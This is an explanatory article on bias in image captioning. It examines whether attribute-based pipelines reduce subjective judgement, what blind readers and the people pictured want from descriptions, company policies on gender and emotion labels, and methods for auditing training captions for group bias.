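# Bias in image captioning, and whether attribute-based pipelines reduce subjective judgement

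## What captioning systems do and what the objectivity claim says

An image captioning model takes an image and returns a description in ordinary language, which may be a sentence or, these days, often a paragraph. Companies use these captions to index search results and to let virtual assistants describe photographs. But Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* that the use researchers mention most often is describing images for blind and low-vision people.

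A caption about a person can carry a stereotype or someone's personal opinion. Some builders try to prevent this by having the system first extract a list of features, such as hair colour, eyeglasses or a smile, and then write the caption or compute a verdict from that list. They expect the list to be less subjective than a free description. Whether they are right depends partly on what captioning models learn, and from whom.

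### From photograph to sentence

COCO, a collection of pictures that researchers have long used to train captioning models, includes a photograph of a baseball game. One person described it as "The man at bat readies to swing at the pitch" and added that the umpire was looking on.

A captioning model has two parts. The image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, converts the photograph into lists of numbers that represent its contents. The text generator then writes the caption one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the encoded picture and the caption so far, and adds one of the likelier words. After "The man at bat", it might give "swings" a high probability, "readies" a lower one and "sleeps" almost none.

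These probabilities come from training. The builders give the model photographs with captions written by people, called reference captions, and adjust its parameters to make the words of those captions more probable. So the model learns what people tend to write about a picture, which is not quite the same as what the picture shows. If caption writers usually put "man" for a batter, the model will tend to write "man" when there is a bat in the frame, even if the player's face is hidden. Similarly, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which image tagging systems, which attach single words to a picture, often marked female snowboarders as men. The usual training method also favours generic sentences. Wang and colleagues warn that many different images can get the same caption, such as "A person playing tennis."

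The two-part design dates back to early neural captioning systems such as Show and Tell (Vinyals et al., 2015). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to vision-language models, compares the design to machine translation, with the picture replacing the foreign sentence. According to the survey *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025), later systems learned to focus on a different region of the picture for each word, and some also took a list of detected objects as input.

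Most captions now come from vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take images and text as input and produce text. They join an image encoder to a large language model already trained on a huge body of text. According to *CapArena* (2025), a benchmark study of detailed captioning, training typically runs in two stages, first on large numbers of captions and then on following instructions. The models write captions in response to a prompt, such as "Describe the image in one sentence," which *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) uses.

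This change means that a stereotype in the output can come from the image-text pairs or from the much larger body of ordinary text used to train the language model. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) notes that the pairs are a small fraction of the model's training text, yet training on them still pulls its language towards the style of those mostly short texts. The ordinary text also affects the output. Ananth, Liu and Cai (2026), in *VIVECaption*, describe vision-language models that invent objects because they are statistically likely, with no support in the image. Developers also commonly use these models to write training captions for the next models, so some of the newest training captions have no human writer.

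### Where the reference captions come from

In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected 1,026,459 captions for images in COCO (Common Objects in Context). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write five independent captions for each image. They asked workers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, give nobody a proper name, and not guess at what came before or after or at what a person might say. The instructions didn't explain which parts were important, so each worker decided alone, which Wang and colleagues call "an inherently subjective choice".

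To measure how much the workers differed, Chen and colleagues also collected one more human caption for each test image and scored it against the other five. They used BLEU-4, which rewards shared runs of one to four words and has a maximum of 1. The human captions scored 0.217. Much of the gap between that score and 1 comes from paraphrase, and some comes from differences in what people mention. Nearly everyone writes "elephant" when a picture contains one, but people use "bright" inconsistently.

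The paper models this with a single number per word, the probability that a person uses the word when the thing is there. If that probability is 0.2 for eyeglasses, the chance that five independent writers all leave them out is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about a third. Five captions that don't mention glasses are therefore weak evidence that the person wore none.

Conceptual Captions, the other dataset that comes up often in this literature, takes its captions from the web instead of commissioning writers. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) extracted and filtered them from the alt-text on billions of web pages. Alt-text is the description that a page can attach to an image for people who cannot see it. The cleaning pipeline discarded images with pornographic or profane alt-text and replaced names with general labels, so that a film star becomes "actor". Caption quality still varies a good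 deal. Wang and colleagues quote one containing the phrase "make a recipe that will please the whole family". The dataset's 3.3 million images have one caption each, so an auditor cannot compare how different writers describe the same image, as they can with COCO.

### Captions from a list

An attribute is a named feature, such as "eyeglasses" or "young", that a labeller or a model marks as present or absent, or scores. An attribute-based pipeline first predicts a list of attributes and then writes a caption or computes a score from that list. This approach predates neural captioning. *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (Bernardi, Cakici and colleagues, 2016) describes early systems that detected objects, attributes and actions and then fitted them into sentences, for example by filling the slots of a template. It notes that such systems can mention only what is on their predefined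 list and depend on detectors that are not always accurate. Current pipelines often use a vision-language model to fill in a form. *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026), the technical report on a family of models that simulate physical scenes, describes training captions laid out as named fields. The fields for a person include clothing, expression, gender, age, and skin tone and texture.

### Errors, judgements and group bias

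People use "bias" for several faults that need different fixes. If a caption reads "a man in a hat" and the man is bareheaded, the caption contains an error. Anyone who looks closely will agree, and correcting the caption fixes it.

Calling someone "an attractive woman" in a caption is a subjective judgement, meaning one on which careful observers of the same image reasonably differ. Looking more closely at the photograph would not settle it. CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs, labels each face for 40 yes-or-no attributes and lists "Attractive" alongside plainly physical ones such as "Gray Hair". In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) treat the "Attractive" label as the product of the annotators' own socially shaped judgements, and it is hard to see how else to treat it.

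Group bias is a systematic difference in how people of different groups are described or scored, and no single caption can reveal it. Of the CelebA images with the "Attractive" label, 77% show women, according to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019). That share would mean little if three quarters of all the photographs were of women, so the figure to look at is the rate within each group. Park and He report that faces labelled female do receive the label more often than faces labelled male. (These are perceived labels: an onlooker assigned them, and the people in the photographs had no say.)

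The faults can occur separately. Katzman and colleagues discuss taggers that attach professions to images of men and appearance words to images of women. This pattern is a group bias even if every tag is correct. If a system called men and women attractive at the same rate, its labels would still be subjective judgements of strangers' faces. Equal or favourable rates can also mislead. Park and He found that women got the "Attractive" label more often than men overall, but that a set of traits associated with ageing and masculinity lowered the odds of getting it much more for women than for men.

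### Five representational harms

Most of the harm a caption can do to a group of people is representational, meaning it comes from how the group is portrayed. Refusing someone a loan or a job is a different kind of harm. Wang and colleagues use five types of representational harm from Katzman and colleagues.

Denying people the chance to self-identify means assigning them an identity category without their consent, or even their knowledge. Reifying social groups means presenting the link between certain looks and a certain group as natural. A classifier that infers gender from a face does this, since it is built on the assumption that gender is visible and binary. Stereotyping means reproducing oversimplified beliefs that keep a group in a lower position, as when a system tags female doctors as nurses. Erasing means failing to recognise people, or things tied to a group's identity. For example,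 a tagger that does not apply "person" to people wearing hijabs erases Muslims. Demeaning means portraying a group as less deserving of respect. Google Photos notoriously did this when it tagged an image of Black people as gorillas, but Katzman and colleagues also count a system that applies "beautiful" less often to one group than to others.

The version Katzman and colleagues published counts four types of harm and treats the denial of self-identification separately, because it harms particular individuals while the others lower the standing of a whole group. Denying self-identification can lead to any of the other four, so there is no drawback to an auditor keeping all five.

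In one of their examples, which applies directly to feature lists, a system tags a photograph of women suffragists marching as "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are accurate and contain no opinion, but they erase what the picture is about. Deleting every word that names a group, the obvious way to avoid reifying groups, makes this erasure more likely.

### The claim that features are more objective

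In *VIFIDEL*, a method for scoring captions against the objects in an image, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2019) argue that reference captions can be "subjective, ambiguous" and often cover only part of the picture. They describe annotations of objects, attributes and relations as "arguably more general and less ambiguous", and add that these need to be made only once per image and "are not affected by language or style preferences". However, their experiments used only object categories, such as person, car and cow, and left attributes to future work, so they did not test the claim about attributes.

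The objectivity claim has become more common since vision-language models began to produce captions with structured fields. Alibaba's Logics Team (2026), in the *Logics-Parsing-Omni Technical Report*, lists "subjective ambiguity" first among the limitations of traditional captioning and proposes a structured format to fix it. NVIDIA says its named fields improve recall of detail and "annotation consistency". Ananth and colleagues prefer structured captions for their "clarity and consistency", though they concede that these are less flexible, and one of the fields they suggest is mood. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) classifies five image features as "objective" and two as involving subjective judgement. All seven are averages of several people's ratings on a five-point scale, where higher means more favourable, so it seems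 strange to call any of them objective.

The objectivity claim is partly right, because a list of attributes removes paraphrase, which accounts for much of the disagreement between COCO's caption writers. But people still chose the attributes and decided whether each face is attractive. The claim is easier to assess if we split it into three.

One version of the claim is that two labellers, or two runs of a model, agree more often on features than on sentences. This is partly true by construction. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will agree half the time, while two people who each make up a sentence will almost never agree. A fair test has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. A fixed format also doesn't guarantee that the attributes stay the same. *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) compares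 the descriptive terms that vision-language models give for the same concept with and without an image, and with images that focus on the subject or show it in a situation. It finds that the attributes are not stable across these conditions.

Another version of the objectivity claim is that features are more accurate. The best evidence for this comes from questions that have a correct answer. Ananth and colleagues wanted captions for frames of an animated film with seven main characters, so they put a character detector in front of the captioning model. They labelled 310 frames by hand and trained the detector on four fifths of them. On the remaining frames, their mid-sized detector's average number of mistakes fell from 0.87 to 0.21 per frame, and the finished captions also scored better. This improvement depends on there being a fact about which character is in the frame. There is no comparable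 fact to check "Attractive" against, so a model that matches the annotators' labels perfectly may have learned only their taste.

The last version of the objectivity claim is that describing features is fairer. Researchers in accessibility and AI ethics have recommended that a system unable to confirm someone's identity should describe what is visible ("short hair", "a defined jawline") and leave out "she" or "his". In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested whether such phrases are neutral. They asked 304 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given attribute. Of 316 attributes, 53% were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others. Participants saw phrases without pictures and were asked what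 people in general would say, so the study measures shared associations, not how captions affect readers in practice. Still, the results rule out the strong form of the fairness claim, that physical descriptions carry no gender associations at all. Feature-based captions might treat groups more evenly than free captions do, but testing that would require comparing the two across groups.

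## Deciding what a caption may say about a person

An auditor can count faults in captions only after someone has decided which words are faults. For a photograph of a woman with short hair, a captioning system could name her gender ("a woman"), describe only the visible cue ("a person with short hair"), use a neutral word ("a person"), or leave her out. Race, disability, emotion and attractiveness rarely have a neutral word, so the choice for them is usually between naming the characteristic, describing visible cues and saying nothing.

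Reference captions can't settle what a caption may say about a person, because the workers who wrote them each made that choice alone. The usual scores can't either. *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences* (Kapur and Kreiss, 2024) reports this bias in the most popular caption metrics. That leaves the decision to the people who rely on captions and the people who appear in them.

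### What readers and the people in the pictures want

Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people and found that what they wanted to know about a person depended on where the picture appeared. On social networks they wanted facial expressions, which help them decide how to respond to a post. On an employer's website, one participant wanted to know whether the board members were "a bunch of white guys". Another wanted news captions to include race, partly to hold news outlets to account for racial profiling. For dating sites, participants asked for hair colour, body type and sometimes race or skin tone, but none of them had visited one, so those answers are guesses.

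The same portrait may therefore need different captions in a news story and on a jobs page. Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* with 28 interviews about how the content of a description should depend on the reader's goal as well as the image's source.

Participants in the 2020 study were warier of opinions. One did not want "a third party telling me they think someone is handsome or beautiful". But participants said they would be more inclined to ask for an opinion on someone's looks if they knew the person describing the picture. So a subjective judgement can be welcome when the reader has asked for it and knows who made it, but an automatic caption usually meets neither condition.

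Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 people with a stake both in reading captions and in how captions describe them. All used screen readers, which read web pages aloud, and were also Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, non-binary, or transgender. Nineteen said that knowing people's appearance was extremely important when a conversation was about identity. One man had got into an argument online with an activist he didn't know was a woman, and she told him he was talking to her like a typical man.

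The participants largely agreed that a describer who knows the person, or can ask, should use that person's own terms. Otherwise, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete visual details, such as skin tone, hairstyle or a white cane, to identity labels. But a few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, as a form of affirmation. Another participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone without colour perception. Two thought sighted describers should tell the reader about any assumptions they make about someone's identity.

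The figure of 24 out of 25 is not an estimate for blind people in general, because the first author recruited through her own connections, particularly leaders of activist groups. The paper acknowledges that participants may have known more about AI fairness than a random sample would. The interviews are more useful for showing which errors hurt people. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said that being misrepresented had significantly harmed them, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. On that evidence, getting someone's gender wrong in a caption should count as a serious fault.

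The participants split over whether AI should describe race, gender and disability. Six wanted companies to release such descriptions and improve them later, nine wanted companies to deal with the bias first, and ten doubted that the descriptions were appropriate given the discrimination in society.

Be My AI, which describes photographs for users of the Be My Eyes app, mentions gender, age and ethnicity. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), an interview study of its users, reports that they appreciated this detail, and one enjoyed hearing that a friend was East Asian. But eight participants had trouble with the accuracy or sensitivity of the descriptions. In one case the app mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. Another participant objected when it called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead. Her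 version keeps "woman", which Bennett and colleagues' participants would mostly have avoided for a stranger. The complaints about emotion mostly concerned pets. One participant wanted only the facts about a cat that the app had called peaceful and happy, while another liked such guesses as long as she could change them.

Saying too little about a person can also be a problem. In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), an interview study with 21 blind and low-vision people, a few participants complained about excessive caution. One gave the example of a description that says "two people" without saying who is who or mentioning their skin tone and gender.

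### Informing the reader without labelling the person

*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares Facebook's automatic alt text, launched in 2016, with the guidelines of two museums. Thirty annotators picked out the prominent things in a sample of photographs, and Facebook took the 200 most frequent as candidate concepts. It then removed 103 of them, including all gender words and adjectives such as "young" and "happy", which it considered fuzzy and dependent on context. It kept "baby", "child", "beard" and "jewelry". The software mentioned a concept only if it was about 80% confident, and for a few sensitive concepts the threshold was as high as 98%.

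This policy protects the people in the photographs, but it can give the reader very little information. In a 2017 exhibition about the feature, the artist and researcher Lior Zalmanson included a photograph of President Kennedy in his car moments before his assassination, and Facebook's description of it was "Ten people, car."

Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, follows the general rule that blind visitors should hear about whatever sighted visitors can see. It recommends describing skin tone when it is clearly visible, age in broad stages such as "child" or "older person", and gender when it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago uses "person" unless gender is both evident and verifiable. Museums have time to check these details. The Chicago museum holds about 2,500 pieces, while Facebook's users upload 350 million images a day.

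Hanley and colleagues distinguish three reasons to doubt a word that describes a person: the model may be wrong, the category may be one that no picture can reveal, such as gender or an invisible disability, or the word may be correct but not belong in the caption. For example, a model can recognise wheelchairs reliably, and everyone agrees on what they are, but mentioning one can draw needless attention to a person's disability. Confidence thresholds address only the first doubt. Even a 98% confidence score for someone's gender would only predict which label an annotator would choose.

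Describing only visible cues is appealing because it leaves the person shown free to define themselves and gives the reader some of the evidence sighted people use to draw their own conclusions. Hanley and colleagues accept that appeal but raise several objections. Someone still has to choose the cues, and a model will tend to mention crude ones, such as clothing and jewellery, where sighted people use many subtle ones. A reader who hears only "person" and "red nail polish" may put too much weight on the nail polish. People also notice features such as skin tone partly because societies have sorted people by them. Wan and colleagues found that many physical descriptions carry gender associations, which supports the worry that readers will infer too much from a few cues.

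Describing visible cues is still the best default for strangers, because a wrong category label leaves the reader less room for doubt than a detail that only hints at the category. But an audit has to check which cues a system mentions for which people, as well as whether each cue is accurate.

Hanley and colleagues also consider face recognition, which would let a caption name a person instead of describing them. That helps only when the reader knows the person, and it makes the people pictured choose between letting a company identify them and letting it guess their characteristics.

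### Where companies have drawn the line

Facebook's engineers set high confidence thresholds partly because of the 2015 gorilla error in Google Photos. They worried that a blind user, unable to check the picture, might repeat such a label to a friend. In September 2021 Facebook apologised after its software asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. The prompt came from a recommendation feature, so an audit of captions alone would have missed it.

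In 2020 Google replaced "man" and "woman" in its Cloud Vision service's image labels with terms such as "person". According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, the company explained that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". The article cites a University of Colorado study in which commercial systems were over 95% accurate for cisgender men and women, but labelled trans men as women 38% of the time and misclassified people with no gender identity every time, because the systems offered only two genders. Amazon's Rekognition service, however, was still predicting "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021.

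Removing gender words from a description doesn't address its other words. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes an experiment from April 2020 in which Google's service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun". When the experimenter put a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label changed to "monocular". Google updated the system within days. A rule that covered only words for people would have allowed both labels, because neither describes a person.

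Microsoft withdrew much more in 2022, when *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company's Face service would stop inferring emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access that June, and existing customers had a year to stop using these features. Microsoft said it dropped emotion because the term has no agreed definition and the link between facial expression and feeling does not hold across regions and demographic groups. It also warned that customers could use predictions of sensitive attributes to discriminate or deny people services.

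The features Microsoft withdrew include smile and hair detection, although smiles and hair are the kind of visible cue that Bennett and colleagues' participants preferred. A hair detector that any business can buy has more potential for misuse than a mention of hair in a description for a blind reader, and Microsoft kept the withdrawn features for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Restricting the features in this way limits misuse but does not fix their errors. One of Bennett and colleagues' participants, who is neither a man nor a woman, had already found that Seeing AI sometimes described them as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man.

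Google and Microsoft could carry out these decisions by deleting entries from a fixed list. Vision-language models have no such list, so the developer has to put the rule into the training or the prompt and then check the output. The results can be uneven. For example, Be My AI usually gives a gender, but it described one short-haired woman as a "person". It can also volunteer opinions that hardly anyone would put in a rule. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*, a summary of a blind journalist's article, reports that the Be My Eyes chatbot compared her skin unfavourably with an "almost perfect example" and suggested that her jaw was too long.

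In the European Union, part of this decision is legal. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender, age and disability are not on that list. The article also prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It is less clear whether the ban covers a general captioning model that writes "an Asian man" in passing. A pipeline that fills in a "race" field for every face looks much closer to the prohibited systems.

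### A sample specification

This sample is for a general captioning system that has blind people among its readers and usually cannot ask the people in its pictures anything. A museum or a dating site would need different rules. "Source" means text in or beside the image, the person's own profile, or information from the user.

| Characteristic | Default wording | Exception | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
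| Gender | "Person", plus visible clothing and hair | Use the gender or pronouns a source gives | "Man", "she" or "actress" without a source |
| Race | Skin tone on one fixed scale, if people are the main subject | Use the terms a source gives | "Asian" or "Latina" without a source; skin tone for some people and not others |
| Disability | Visible equipment, such as "uses a wheelchair" | Name the disability if a source does | A guessed diagnosis; "suffers from"; "inspiring" |
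| Age | "Baby", "child" or "adult"; "grey hair" | Give the age a source states | "Old", "young" or a guessed number |
| Emotion | "Smiling", "frowning", "in tears" | Report a feeling a source states | "Happy", "friendly", "threatening" |
| Attractiveness | Nothing | If the user asks, describe the detail in question, such as smudged makeup | "Beautiful", "unflattering", any score |

The disability row follows the same idea as a prompt in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) for "factual and neutral" descriptions without character judgements.

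These rules apply to every caption:

1. Treat a missing detail as a fault if the picture makes little sense without it, even when every word in the caption is accurate.
2. Apply each default to everyone. If the caption gives a dark-skinned person's skin tone, it must give a light-skinned person's too.
3. If two pictures differ only in a person's skin tone or apparent gender, no other part of the caption should change, including the names of objects.
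4. Fail the release if a single caption calls a person an animal or turns a harmless object in someone's hand into a weapon.
5. For each fault, record the exact word, the row or rule it breaks, the type of representational harm, and whether two reviewers agreed about it without consulting each other.

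## Auditing the captions a model learns from

An auditor should first check the training captions for the faults described in the sample specification, because a captioning model tends to repeat the wording it learns from.

The audit has four steps: find the people in the pictures, label each person's perceived group, compare the wording used for different groups while holding the scene constant, and read samples of the captions.

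### Finding and labelling the people

Some datasets, including COCO, come with a box drawn around each person. For others, auditors run an object detector, a model that draws such boxes automatically. A figure a few pixels high is too small to label, so auditors discard small boxes. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) kept boxes of more than 5,000 pixels and then checked by hand that each contained exactly one person.

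Their workers saw only the cropped person when judging age, gender and race, so that the setting, such as a kitchen or a football pitch, could not influence their judgement. Three workers labelled each person, and the majority label was used. Workers also need an "unsure" option, or they will guess.

Gender labels taken from captions, where a picture counts as showing a woman if a caption says "woman", are a poor substitute for labels from workers. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) compared the two in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. The captions gave the right label for only 3,591 of the 10,780 COCO pictures to which the workers had given a single gender. About a third of the labels taken from captions went to pictures that the workers could not reliably label with one gender, for instance because the person was too small. The method is also circular, because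 it assumes that captions are right about gender, which is one of the things the auditor wants to check.

An auditor can also count gendered words in the reference captions for the "unsure" pictures, where any such word is a guess. *BioPro* (2025), a method for reducing gender bias, tests captioning models in this way on 3,410 COCO pictures in which the person's gender is unclear, perhaps because they have their back to the camera.

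### Counting one word

In an invented example, a dataset has 4,000 pictures that show only women and 8,000 that show only men, with one caption each. The auditor checks for "happy", which the sample specification counts as a fault. The word appears in 80 captions from each group, or 20 per 1,000 for women and 10 per 1,000 for men.

The log-odds ratio is the usual way to compare the two rates. The odds of a word are the number of captions that contain it divided by the number that don't, which gives 80/3,920 = 0.0204 for women and 80/7,920 = 0.0101 for men. The ratio of these odds is 2.02, and its natural logarithm is 0.70. A log-odds ratio of 0 would mean no difference, and a negative value would mean that the odds were higher for men.

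*Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) estimates the variance of this ratio as roughly one divided by the first count plus one divided by the second. Here that is 1/80 + 1/80, which gives a standard error of 0.16, so 0.70 is more than four standard errors from zero. The same method adds counts from a background text to every word, which stops a word that occurs twice in one group and never in the other from ranking first. Counting the captions that contain a word, as *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) does with documents, prevents repetition within a caption from inflating the count. When each picture has five captions, counting pictures is safer, since five descriptions of the same scene are not independent.

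The next step is to hold the scene constant, here by separating posed pictures from the rest.

| Pictures | Women: captions with "happy" | Men: captions with "happy" | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 of 4,000 (20 per 1,000) | 80 of 8,000 (10 per 1,000) | 0.70 |
| Posed | 64 of 2,000 (32 per 1,000) | 32 of 1,600 (20 per 1,000) | 0.48 |
| Not posed | 16 of 2,000 (8 per 1,000) | 48 of 6,400 (7.5 per 1,000) | 0.07 |

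Much of the gap arose because half of the women are posing, compared with a fifth of the men, and people who pose tend to smile. The imbalance is realistic. Garcia and colleagues found that 42.8% of the women they labelled in Conceptual Captions were posing, compared with 21% of the men, while 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women were doing sport. A model trained on such data still learns to connect women with posing, so an auditor should report the difference in scenes between women and men as a separate finding.

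A gap of 0.48 remains among the posed pictures, a little over two standard errors from zero. Perhaps the women in them smile more, or perhaps writers call an expression "happy" on a woman but don't mention it on a man. Counts can't distinguish these explanations, so the auditor has to read the 96 captions beside their pictures.

### What caption writers add to the picture

Flickr30K is a dataset of more than 30,000 pictures with five crowdsourced descriptions each. Its builders assumed that people who knew nothing about a picture's context would describe only what it showed. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, browsed the pictures alongside their descriptions and found that writers often included things the pictures did not show.

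In one picture, a blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms look at each other. One of the five caption writers described only that. Two wrote that her boss was scolding or criticising her, and one of them called her "hot". Another wrote that a manager was talking to an employee about job performance, and the last wrote that the two were Sonic employees talking about work. Collecting five captions per picture, which is meant to dilute one person's odd ideas, doesn't help much when several writers make the same assumption.

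Van Miltenburg sorts these unwarranted inferences into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. Caption writers called many dark-skinned people African-American whether or not the picture came from the United States. They described older people with children as parents, men and women as lovers, and a man in a workshop as a graphics designer. An auditor can find many of these cases by searching for words such as "boss", "mother" and "girlfriend", but a person has to decide whether the picture supports the word.

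Stereotypes also affect which true details writers mention. Van Miltenburg looked at all 697 pictures whose captions contain "baby". Captions mentioned the baby's race or skin colour for five of the 504 pictures of white babies, three of the 66 of Asian babies and four of the 36 of Black babies. These counts are small and come from a search for a few fixed phrases, which would miss others, so the exact rates are unreliable. But the pattern has appeared elsewhere. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, found that Dutch and German writers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast them with another person in the picture. English-language writers mentioned it without such a contrast five times in about 5,000 descriptions.

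Which people count as the default depends on the writer. The 2017 paper describes a comparison in which English-language writers called a woman "Asian" and Chinese writers called her "middle-aged". In a pilot study, Japanese writers often described COCO pictures as "foreign".

*On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) reports that crowdworkers often speculate even though the guidelines forbid it. Better instructions might still reduce the guessing.

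### COCO with the scene held constant

Zhao and colleagues audited COCO's 2014 validation images, including every person who appeared large enough in the picture, for a total of 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Mechanical Turk workers labelled each person's gender as male, female or unsure, and their skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The researchers hid images with known answers in each batch and rejected workers who got those wrong. For most of the analysis, they merged types 1 to 3 into "lighter" and types 4 to 6 into "darker".

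Men outnumbered women two to one, and lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people 7.5 to one. Only 226 of the images, or 1.4%, counted as showing darker-skinned women, so any figure for that group is unreliable.

The researchers then searched the human captions for racial terms. They estimate that writers used one for 0.54% of people who appeared to be Black and 0.03% of people who appeared to be white. The training captions also contained 1,691 instances of profane language, including racial slurs.

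The pictures also differed, with lighter-skinned people appearing more often with indoor objects and darker-skinned people with outdoor ones. To separate differences in the pictures from differences in the wording, Zhao and colleagues painted over the people with each image's average colour and used an image recognition network to represent what was left as numbers. They paired each image of a darker-skinned person with one of a lighter-skinned person in a similar scene, and kept the closest 40% of pairs, or 876 images. A classifier given only the painted-over pictures could not distinguish the two groups.

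Some differences in the human captions remained after this control. On a sentiment scale from -1 to 1, captions averaged 0.073 for lighter-skinned people and 0.059 for darker-skinned people, a statistically significant but very small difference. A classifier given only which of the 100 most common words appeared in a caption, excluding racial terms, predicted the group with a score of 61.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

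Zhao and colleagues also tested six captioning models trained on COCO, three older ones and three newer ones that use the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In the table below, the quality gap is the difference in CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches the consensus of the human-written ones. A positive gap means the model scored higher on pictures of lighter-skinned people. The last column gives the score for guessing the group from the word choice in captions of the matched pictures.

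| Captions from | Type | Quality gap | Guessing the group from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 61.8 |
| FC | older | -0.8 | 65.9 |
| Att2in | older | 2.7 | 62.8 |
| DiscCap | older | 0.6 | 63.0 |
| Transformer | newer | 3.2 | 66.0 |
| AoANet | newer | 1.9 | 68.0 |
| Oscar | newer | 3.0 | 64.4 |

The quality gaps are small relative to the models' overall CIDEr scores, which ran from 71 to 120. There was no gap in SPICE, which checks whether a caption names the right objects, attributes and relations. The models' captions carried less sentiment than the human ones and did not widen the sentiment difference. The racial terms disappeared from most models' captions. The exception was the model called Transformer, which used racial or cultural terms for 14 pictures, ten of which had no such terms in their human captions. It wrongly described one group as "indians".

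The paper concludes that bias appears to be growing as captioning models advance, but its evidence is mixed. All three newer models have a quality gap, compared with one of the three older ones. On word choice, though, the oldest design, FC, does about as badly as Transformer and worse than Oscar.

The differences in word choice may also reflect differences that remained between the matched scenes. The words in the human captions that best predicted the group included "cake", "train", "cat" and "clock", which name things that are either in the picture or not. The check on the matching was weak, because it used only 176 test pictures. I would treat the difference in how often writers mention race as the firmest result, because it does not depend on the objects in the scene.

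### Data too large to label by hand

Garcia and colleagues labelled 35,347 people in 18,889 pictures from Conceptual Captions. White men appeared 13,651 times and Black women 823 times. They conclude that this dataset is more skewed than COCO, because the gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points, against 23.7 in COCO. But the COCO workers marked about a quarter of people "unsure", which shrinks every percentage-point gap. COCO has 2.0 men per woman, while Conceptual Captions has 1.8. COCO is also more skewed by skin tone, with 7.5 lighter-skinned people for each darker-skinned person, against about five in Conceptual Captions. Auditors who compare datasets should therefore calculate shares only among the people who received a label.

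LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million web pictures with their alt-text, is too large to label by hand, so Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automated the labelling in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. A detector found 276 million person boxes, and the researchers kept the 200 million that were at least 30 pixels on each side. Three vision-language models labelled a sample for perceived gender and race. The researchers trained small classifiers mostly on the cases where all three models agreed, then used them to label the rest. In a check on 648 pictures, two human annotators agreed with each other on race only slightly more than they did with the classifier.

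To look for harmful associations, Girrbach and colleagues retrieved every picture whose alt-text contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those pictures with the dataset as a whole. The share of men was 57% higher than expected. The share of people labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times the expected share. The shares of white and East Asian people were each 22% lower. Negative text followed a similar pattern. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women, and the Middle Eastern group had the highest figure, at 40%.

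These counts do not control for what the images show. Many of the captions may be accurate reports of wars and arrests, and the alt-text describes the whole picture, so the person in it could be a victim or a police officer. The word list also includes "battery", which on a shopping site usually means a power source rather than a crime. The association can still be harmful, because a model trained on the pairs can learn it without the reasons for it.

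Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether models learn such associations. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among the pictures captioned with that word. They measured how strongly the word leans towards women in CLIP, a model that matches images with text and that some captioning models use as their image encoder. With Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, they made 100 pictures per word and counted the women. A straight line fitted to the dataset figures predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in the two models.

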